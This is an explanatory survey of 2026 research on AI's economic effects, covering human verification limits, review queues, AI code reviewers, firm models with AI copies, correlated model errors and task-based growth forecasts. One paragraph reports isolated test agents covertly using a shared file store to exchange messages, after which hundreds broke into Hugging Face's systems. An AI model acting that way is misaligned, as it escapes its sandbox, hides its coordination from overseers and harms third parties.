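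Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

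Experts also miss many errors when checking is their whole task. In a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors researchers had planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 ratings were wrong, the experts would catch 22 and object to 95 correct ones, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken.

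Such rates matter a great deal for long tasks. In the earlier example of a 20-step task with one retry per step, a checker who caught 44 percent of mistakes would raise the chance of finishing to only 55 percent, even with no false alarms, compared with 86 percent for a checker who caught 90 percent.

### Human checking as the scarce input

Checking also limits how much time AI can save. If a report takes 90 minutes to write by hand and 25 minutes to check, AI can speed up the work by at most a factor of 3.6, even if it writes the report instantly. Lijo calculates the same limit for GPT-5 on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, from the time experts spent reviewing its work. When the time experts spent redoing failures was included, the measured speedup was a factor of 1.12 to 1.39, compared with the factor of roughly 100 in OpenAI's announcement.

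Lijo also calculates how long a sensible person would spend checking a draft. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, and wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10 percent and about four minutes at 2 percent. In both cases 0.85 percent of the finished work still contains an error, because the person checks less when the model is better. Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate.

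Someone who believes an AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes a task in this example, at an error rate of 10 percent. Dealing with the extra errors later turns that into a net loss of 33 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in a company brief. When he told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, instead of none. (This was one model with explicit costs, so it is only suggestive about people.)

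*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy by comparing the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification depends on the checker's wage and experience and on how long a mistake takes to show, which may be milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for an investment. AI labour adds to useful output only where both costs are low enough. A person who needs 15 minutes per check can approve at most 32 pieces of work in an eight-hour day, however many agents the firm runs.

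The firm can then leave agents idle or use work that nobody has checked. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards using unchecked work, because a firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the harm. They also expect people who can check the work to become scarcer, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over, and experienced staff help train AI to replace them by writing down what they know.

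Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, which AI can do. The remaining checks need a person, but the theory doesn't predict how much checking will remain. Their basic formula for the cost of verifying also leaves out improvements in checking software. Whether human checking becomes the main limit on growth depends on how fast that software improves.

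### When faster drafts lengthen the queue

Checkers usually have a queue of work, so a task that comes back for repair delays everything behind it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that takes an hour per task by hand, with little variation. With AI, reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15 percent of drafts contain an error that gets past the review and later takes about 2.3 hours to repair. The average time per task is $0.5 + 0.15 \times 2.33 = 0.85$ hours, so AI saves nine minutes of human attention per task.

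The average wait before the team starts on a task depends on more than the average length of a task. If $A$ tasks arrive per hour, at random times, and each takes a time $T$, the wait is

$$W = \frac{A \, E[T^2]}{2\,(1 - A\,E[T])}$$

where $E$ means the average. Squaring $T$ gives the long repairs much more weight. In minutes, the example works out as follows:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, with AI | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, with AI |
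|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 12 | 68 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 110 | 111 |
| 0.9 | 297 | 187 | 357 | 238 |

AI lengthens the wait unless more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, at which point the team would be close to overload without it. The harm is small in this example because the total time barely changes at moderate loads, but it grows quickly if repairs take longer. If repairs took three hours on average, with the same relative spread, the total time at 0.6 tasks an hour would rise from 110 minutes to 157, although AI would still save three minutes of attention per task.

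When tasks arrive faster than a team can handle them, AI can help the team keep up if reviewing and repairing its work takes less time than doing the tasks by hand. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the team in the example would have to use AI for at least 61 percent of them. If repairs averaged more than three hours and 20 minutes, no amount of AI would help.

Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a busy team should check less, since every minute spent on one draft delays the others. In one of their examples, as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, the team's best policy changes from not checking drafts with up to an 11 percent chance of error to not checking those with up to 33 percent. Scrutiny can therefore fall just when the drafts get worse, even if nobody is careless. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a real workplace.

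### Tests, proofs and AI checkers

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI can take over checking software. An agent can read the whole program and its history, run the tests, fix what it finds, and check just as carefully at any hour.

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, described the bug in its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent for a model from five months earlier. Each Opus 5 review cost \$2.97 and took about ten minutes. The researchers chose the sample so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. People and the best AI together would have caught 82.1 percent.

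AI reviewers also have weak spots. On 800 changes from one company's private code, the best models did up to 25.5 percent worse. Fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the change itself, and finding the rest took knowledge of the project. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that one commercial tool detected only 8.1 percent of known defects, even though 78 percent of its comments were useful.

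Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93, so their blind spots overlap only partly. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. He did not count false alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports the same weakness in AI checks of clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy failed to make those checks usable. The physicians who reviewed patient messages also missed many errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

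Checking takes the least work where a program can compare the result with something fixed. In mathematics, software can confirm a proof, but people still have to make sure that it answers the intended question. Two of the geometry answers that Khaitan and colleagues received were correct only because the written problem had left out a condition. Automatic tests can check software, as far as they cover what users need, and anyone can compare a figure in a report with the company filing it came from. Business strategy has nothing fixed to compare it with, and a tax return is somewhere in between. Software can confirm that every sum matches the client's records, but it can't use them to detect a second job that the client forgot to mention.

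## How firms combine people and AI with different strengths

People, like AI, are better at some things than others, and firms exist partly to combine people with different strengths. An accountant who is excellent with figures but awkward with clients may never hear about a client's second job, so an accounting firm can send a more sociable colleague to the meeting. A company considering replacing its staff with AI therefore has to compare the AI with a team, which is often a much harder standard than the average person.

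Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built an economic model of that comparison. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded.

### Coders, writers and copies

Their main example has two skills, coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. To find a firm's *competence* $L$, the model averages its members' coding skills ($\bar{y}_1$) and their writing skills ($\bar{y}_2$), and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

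$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

As in O-ring production, a weak skill holds back a strong one.

| Firm | Average coding | Average writing | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Six coders | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One copy of an AI with 3 at both skills | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A thousand copies of that AI | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The AI beats every coder and every writer when they are tested individually, but it does worse than the balanced team. Running more copies of the AI doesn't help because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage *mosaic intelligence*.

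### How large a firm should be

If combining people is so useful, one might expect a single firm to hire everyone. The model prevents this with a separate ability, *coordination*, which covers how well someone communicates and works towards the firm's goals. In a firm of $m$ members with average coordination $\bar{y}_*$, each member produces

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{\bar{y}_*-1}$$

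where $\phi$ is 1.75 in the example. The exponential term is the gain from dividing the work more finely, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping more colleagues informed and in agreement, and it gets worse with size whenever $\bar{y}_*$ is below 1. Output per member peaks at the firm's best size:

$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-\bar{y}_*} - 1$$

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. More skilled members produce more, but they don't make a larger firm worthwhile.

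| Average coordination | Best size | Output per member, compared with coordination of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.0 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Grows with size |

Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so twelve of them do best as two firms of six. The economy also has two coordinators, with skills of only 1 and 1 but a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than anyone else. In a firm with six specialists, a coordinator raises the best size to seven and earns 2.41, while each specialist earns 4.15. (The unit of pay is the cost of running one copy of the AI.)

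### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then add AI to this economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like at a cost of 1 each, and a person who leaves the industry gets 0.25. The economy has one very large market and one small niche market. Imas and colleagues chose the numbers to make the mechanisms visible and stress that the results are not forecasts. They call their formula for output "a little 'ad hoc'".

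| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | AI firms | Specialists | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | All work, pay 4.15 | All work, pay 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | About the average person's | About the average person's | About 7 copies | All work, pay 2.90 | All work, pay 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | Better than anyone's | About the average person's | About 7 copies | All work, pay 0.39 | All work, pay 0.48 |
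| Supercooperative | Not above the best person's | Above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | All work | Some lose their jobs |
| Superintelligent | Better than anyone's | Above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Work in the niche market | Lose their jobs |

By the formula above, a copy of minimal AGI, with the average person's competence (1.69) and coordination (0.78), makes about 4.9 units, while members of the mixed human firms average 13. Unlike people, copies aren't scarce, so AI firms keep entering until the price of a unit drops from 0.30 to about 0.20, which is what it costs them to make. Everyone keeps their job and the human teams make as much as before, but the lower price cuts specialists' pay by 30 percent.

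An AI with a jagged profile would help some workers and hurt others. Suppose the AI had a coder's abilities, 9 and 1, and a coordination of 0.75. No firm would pay a coder more than 1, the cost of a copy of the AI. But a firm of three writers and three AI coders could pay each writer about 4.6, more than writers earned before, even with the price down at 0.20.

Supercompetent AI is better than anyone at both tasks, but firms that use it still have about seven copies, because skill doesn't change the best firm size. Specialists keep their jobs because their wages are low. In a balanced team, each specialist makes 13.8 units for a wage of 0.39, so a copy that costs 1 has to make more than 35 units to produce more cheaply than they do. Coordinators now earn more than specialists, because one person who coordinates well raises the output of several very skilled copies that don't coordinate well.

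These falls in pay look catastrophic partly because of the unit used to measure pay. Firms in the model make no profit, so the average wage in a human team always buys as much of the product as the average member makes, which is 13.8 units for a balanced team, with or without AI. But the specialists can now buy much less of everything that AI has not made cheaper, such as housing.

When AI coordination passes 1, each copy produces more the larger the firm is, so one enormous AI firm can undersell all others in the large market, even if its copies have only modest skills. Human firms survive in the niche market, which is too small for an AI firm to do this. The coordinators do worst, because the AI now does what made them valuable. Specialists still have work with superintelligent AI, but Imas and colleagues model only AI that has just crossed the threshold, not what happens as it improves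 further.

Crossing the threshold might affect which firms produce the output more than how much is produced. At a coordination of 1.01, a firm with a million copies produces only about 7 percent more per copy than a firm with a thousand. In a market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller, that advantage is enough to win every customer, but it would not transform an economy. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

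### Gradual and sudden job losses

The same model can produce slow or abrupt job losses, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. Imas and colleagues show this by raising the pay available elsewhere to 1, equal to the cost of a copy.

In one case the AI coordinates very well (0.96) and its two task skills rise together from 3 to 3.4. A niche firm that employs both people and AI cuts its specialists little by little, from 4.58 to none by the time the skills reach about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

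In the other case, the AI's task skills stay at 4, below the balanced team's 5, and only its coordination improves. People and AI work in separate firms that compete on cost. A copy of the AI makes 12.2 units when its coordination is 0.80 and 14.1 when it is 0.86, while a specialist in a balanced team makes 13.8 throughout. All twelve specialists have jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, and then none do, although the AI never becomes as competent as they are.

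Firms combine people and AI when their skills are complementary, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. People and AI work in separate firms when combining them gains little, for example because both are good at the same tasks and people coordinate much better. An economy can also move from one situation to the other, with employment declining gradually and then collapsing. A small improvement in coordination, which benchmarks of task skills would not detect, could set off the collapse.

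Imas and colleagues see early signs of their model in current data. Work and earnings fell on online freelance platforms, where workers have no team around them, after AI chatbots arrived. They also cite a finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar new companies, which they interpret as AI shrinking firms. But their model measures a firm's size by its AI copies as well as its people, and the 25 percent figure covers only employees. A start-up with few employees and hundreds of agents might be large by the model's measure.

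### Do AI models share their weak spots?

The human teams' advantage depends on AI being less varied than people. Imas and colleagues assume there is only one type of AI. If a developer sold one model with skills of 9 and 1 and another with skills of 1 and 9, a firm could combine them to match the coders and writers' competence of 5.

Copies of one model do seem to add little to one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this with a formula that statisticians use for samples whose members resemble each other. If $N$ agents give answers with a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

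$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. On hard multiple-choice questions, agents that debated their answers had a correlation of about 0.85, so 30 of them were worth about 1.2. Agreement isn't necessarily a fault, since 30 agents that are all right also agree, but a separate measure of whether the agents were right on the same questions reached a similar ceiling. Debate helped somewhat, mostly because the agents thought again. Reconsidering their own answers gave them nearly the same gain as reading those of others. Only mixing models from different families got past the ceiling. Most of the models were small and open, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the leading ones.

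Models from different companies differ more than copies of one model do, but their errors still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

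*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in earlier research on human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. The human figures come from different questions, so the gap is approximate.

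The evidence from error-checking is more favourable to mixed AI teams. In Litvak's test, the AI reviewers together found many more of the planted errors than the best one did alone. Different models therefore catch errors that others miss, at least to some extent, and developers could increase this effect by deliberately training specialist models. Treating AI as a single type is a fair approximation for now, but nothing in the technology guarantees that it will remain one.

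### How well do agents work together?

The other main assumption is that today's AI coordinates poorly. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks. These failure rates are weak evidence about coordination, since a single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools and computing budget. On a planning game, where each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which splits into parts that agents can do in parallel, teams with a central coordinator did 81 percent better. Mistakes grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their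 results before combining them, but 4.4-fold when a central agent checked them. *Organizing Intelligence* cites the planning losses and the 17.2 figure but omits the gains on financial analysis and the 4.4 figure.

Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. If that still holds, teams of agents have lost some of their advantage as single agents have improved.

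Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to communication, because each agent has to compress what it knows into messages. Imas and colleagues expect AI to escape this limit eventually, since copies of one model could hand over their complete working state, which no person can do. For now, developers often coordinate agents by giving each a fixed role, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, describes how a swarm, a large group of agents working in parallel, built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

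Toby Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is about as useful as giving one agent three to five times as much text to think with, according to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 475*. Four agents needed twice the total computation of one agent to do equally well, but could in theory finish in half the time. Imas and colleagues translate this into an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, far below the threshold of 1, which means that doubling the number of agents raises output by 40 to 60 percent. They note that the estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner. It also treats extra thinking as output, although ten times the thinking rarely solves ten times as many problems.

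Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, similarly thinks that more agents mainly add speed and that their help with harder problems may run out quickly. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. Many people, though, credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

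In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test discovered a shared store of software files and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as a breakdown of coordination, while Clark cites it as proof that agents can achieve more together than separately. The agents did coordinate, but on something their developers had not asked for. In the model, communicating well and pursuing the firm's goals are one ability, but these agents communicated well without adequately pursuing the firm's goals.

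### When help is worth paying for

A balanced team reaches a competence of 5 only if the coders' program and the writers' manual fit together into one product. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) examines what happens to pay when people and AI can't always combine their work like this. In its model, every problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1 in each of two kinds of knowledge, such as tax law and employment law. The AI knows more than people about one and less about the other. A person or AI working on a problem can ask the other for help, which takes some of the helper's time.

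Under *superadditive communication*, the two can combine partial answers, so they succeed if each half of the problem is within reach of at least one of them. Under *additive communication*, a helper can only hand over a complete solution, so one of them has to be able to solve the whole problem alone. When AI does the work and a person helps, pay is

$$w = \frac{1}{c} \times P(\text{help is useful} \mid \text{the AI asks for it})$$

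where $c$ is the share of the person's working time that each request takes.

The table applies the model to a person who knows 0.2 of the AI's strong subject and 0.8 of its weak one. Each request takes half a unit of the helper's time, and all difficulties are equally likely. Pay is the highest any arrangement allows, including one where the person does the work and the AI helps.

| AI's knowledge of its strong and weak subjects | Pay if only complete answers are useful | Pay if partial answers combine |
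|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.31 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 and 0 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Improving the AI's strong subject raises the worker's pay whether or not partial answers can be combined, because the AI stops asking about problems the worker could not have helped with. Improving its weak subject lowers pay if partial answers can be combined, because the AI no longer needs the help the worker was good at giving. If only complete answers are useful, it raises pay, because the worker could rarely help anyway and gains more from an AI that can solve whole problems. This worker is therefore best off with an AI that is as jagged as possible in the first case and equally good at everything in the second.

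Ide and Talamàs find that progress in what AI already does well never lowers pay, whereas in *Organizing Intelligence* pay collapses when AI becomes supercompetent. The models differ less than this suggests, because Ide and Talamàs measure pay in units of the product, and by that measure the specialists' pay in *Organizing Intelligence* barely changes. Ide and Talamàs also assume that everyone has the same skills, so their model can't show a coder losing while a writer gains.

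Which column applies probably varies by workplace. Ide and Talamàs point out that existing studies of people working with AI measure how well the pair does but not whether the two combined partial answers. A researcher could find out by giving the same problems to the person, the AI and the pair, and counting the problems that only the pair solved. If only complete answers are useful, there should be almost no such problems.

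## How much the whole economy gains when some tasks stay slow

A firm that lacks a skill can hire someone who has it, but a whole economy is limited to the people and machines it has, so if all of them are slow at something that most production needs, total output suffers. Economists disagree about how much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Much of that gap comes from different estimates of how much slow tasks limit the gains from fast ones and how quickly machines take over the slow ones.

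### The elasticity of substitution

Most of the models in this dispute treat the economy as one product made from many tasks. If $Y$ is total output and $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ are the outputs of the tasks, then

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \alpha_1 Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_2 Y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \dots$$

The weights $\alpha$ set the importance of each task, and $\sigma$ is the *elasticity of substitution*. If the price of one task rises 1 percent relative to another, buyers use about $\sigma$ percent less of it relative to the other. At $\sigma = 0$ they can't substitute at all, as with left and right shoes.

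The dividing line is $\sigma = 1$. Below it the exponent is negative, so a task with almost no output adds a very large term to the sum and pushes $Y$ towards zero, which makes every task essential. A task with unlimited output adds a term of zero, which leaves $Y$ finite. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the exponent is −1, and the formula becomes the harmonic mean that *Organizing Intelligence* applies to the skills in a firm.

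### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this formula to work out how much an economy gains if machines do some of its tasks without limit:

1. Divide the equation by its left side. The terms on the right now add up to 1, and in a competitive market each one equals the share of total spending that goes to that task.
2. Call the combined share of the tasks that machines will take over $s$. The other tasks have a share of $1-s$.
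3. Let the output of the first group become infinite. Its terms vanish and the others stay as they were, so $Y^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$ shrinks to $1-s$ times its old value.
4. Solve for output:
$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table gives output as a multiple of its old level.

| Share of spending made free | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
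|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.38 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by about 2 percent at $\sigma = 0.5$ and by less than 1 percent at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. An infinite supply of that would raise GDP by 19 percent at 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. Spread over 20 years, a 19 percent gain would add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

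The results are very sensitive to $\sigma$, and published figures don't all use the same value. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published a related article by Chad Jones, reports on his blog Conversable Economist (2026) that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. That figure matches the table's result for $\sigma = 0.2$, not the one for $\sigma = 0.3$.

### Baumol's cost disease

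Machines can deliver most of the gain without being infinitely good. Suppose the fast tasks initially account for a third of spending and $\sigma$ is 0.5.

| Output of the fast tasks | Total output | Share of spending on the fast tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0% |

A tenfold improvement produces a gain of 43 percent out of a possible 50, and another tenfold improvement adds about 6 percentage points. So if an AI is already far better than people at mathematics, getting even better at it adds little unless the AI also becomes useful for tasks that are still slow.

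The last column shows *Baumol's cost disease*, an effect the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Musicians need as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, while factory workers produce far more per hour. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Across the economy, spending shifts towards activities that improve slowly, and overall growth slows towards their pace.

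Computing seems to have followed this pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Chad Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, since someone must still decide what to compute. The share of American business income that goes to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3 percent. If $\sigma$ were above 1, the steep fall in the price of computing should have raised this share.

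### Where the freed workers go

The gain formula holds the output of the slow tasks fixed, as if everyone whose work became free then went home. Suppose instead that people did all the work to begin with, could do any of it equally well, and spread themselves evenly over what remained. Each remaining task would get $1/(1-s)$ times as much labour, which multiplies output by that factor again:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \times \frac{1}{1-s} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

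At $\sigma = 0.3$, automating a third of the work now adds 78 percent to output instead of 19, and automating 95 percent multiplies output by 72 instead of 3.6. This is the focus effect for a whole country. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same ceiling for research. An accountant needs time to become an electrician, so the actual gain is probably between the results of the two formulas, and closer to the larger one over decades than over years.

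Near-term estimates are small mainly because few tasks are involved. As Catalini and colleagues report, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, and by less than 0.53 percent once he allowed for tasks that are hard to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much over the decade.

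### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to explain American growth since 1950. They start with *total factor productivity*, the part of growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of more labour and more machinery. In the private business sector it grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. They split this up as follows:

1. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks that were essential in each industry in 1950 and still are, and then to estimate what fraction of them machines did in each period. For private business the answer went from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.
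2. As people leave tasks to machines, they concentrate on fewer. With $\sigma = 0.3$, that raises the effective labour of each worker by $1.7/(1-0.3) \approx 2.4$ percent a year.
3. The official data imply that effective labour per worker grew by 2.3 percent a year. Almost nothing is left over, −0.1 percent, for people getting better at the tasks themselves or for any other source.
4. Better machines must therefore explain all the rest. Machines earn 35 percent of income, so to produce 1.2 percent growth they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

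The calculation assumes that machines first take the tasks where human labour is expensive. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox. People hardly improved in the data, which already remove the effect of education. A graduate today without a computer probably isn't much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the task improves at a machine's pace instead of a person's. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, with the machines improving just as fast, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work, and their share of income would have fallen to nearly zero.

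The results depend on estimates from ChatGPT, which a disclaimer in Jones and Tonetti's January draft calls the key "weak link." If automation ran at half the estimated rate, the lower bound on the machines' lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. That would remove most of the evidence that machines improved quickly, though it wouldn't prove that they improved slowly. The choice of $\sigma$ affects the size of the result more than its direction. At 0.1, the freeze would have reduced growth by 57 percent. At 0.5, it would have reduced growth by 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen.

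### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti model future growth as a feedback loop in which more output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in the private business sector. Growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth.

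In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, which would easily count as economic transformation. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person. Infinite income only means that the equations no longer describe anything real.

These figures come from the March 2026 draft, and they differ in other versions of the work. The January draft put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which explosive growth arrived after a delay of 75 years. Jones's May slides show the computer-like economy reaching 13 percent growth instead of about 10. Since Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, the broad contrast between the two simulations deserves more weight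 than any single number.

In the long run everything depends on the last few tasks.

| | Every task automated | Human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | 3% of tasks always need people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, if AI continues the past | Explodes | Rises towards 19% a year | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| Share of income going to capital | Rises to 100% | Stays near 36% | Falls to zero |

The last column shows cost disease at its most extreme. Machine output becomes so plentiful that it is almost free, nearly all spending goes to the 3 percent of tasks that people do, and the economy grows only as fast as people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they say they chose by introspection. They suggest that work such as rewiring a renovated building or calming an elderly patient with dementia through the night might stay human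 for decades.

If AI continues past trends, growth figures for the next 75 years would look practically the same in all three cases. So in this model, whether AI will ever do everything, which economists and AI developers often debate, barely affects growth over the next few decades unless machines improve much faster than they have.

### Does a past elasticity apply to AI?

Jones and Tonetti take $\sigma = 0.3$ from studies of how easily machinery replaces workers. One review of these studies found an average of 0.3, and newer studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on $\sigma$, because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

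The value of $\sigma$ may not stay constant. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train a computer-vision system before they can use it. As adoption spreads, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. This elasticity isn't the same as $\sigma$, but the result suggests that an elasticity measured at one stage of automation may not hold at another. This is a problem for optimistic forecasts too, because AI could look like an easy substitute for labour early on and hit its weak links later.

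A formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper allows a rough test of how much the choice matters. The strength of the feedback from growth to more growth is about

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + x/(1-\sigma)}{3}$$

where $x$ is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in percent. Growth eventually explodes if $\Phi$ is above 1.

| | $x = 1.7$ (private business) | $x = 4$ (computers) |
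|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.3$ | About 1 | About 2 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 1.3 | 2.8 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, even the history-like economy eventually explodes, but this would take roughly 170 years under Jones and Tonetti's approximation for the timing, with growth starting at 2 percent. With computer-like automation and $\sigma = 0.3$, the same approximation gives 23 years. Within the range of published estimates, the pace of automation matters more for this century than the elasticity.

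### Is the list of tasks fixed?

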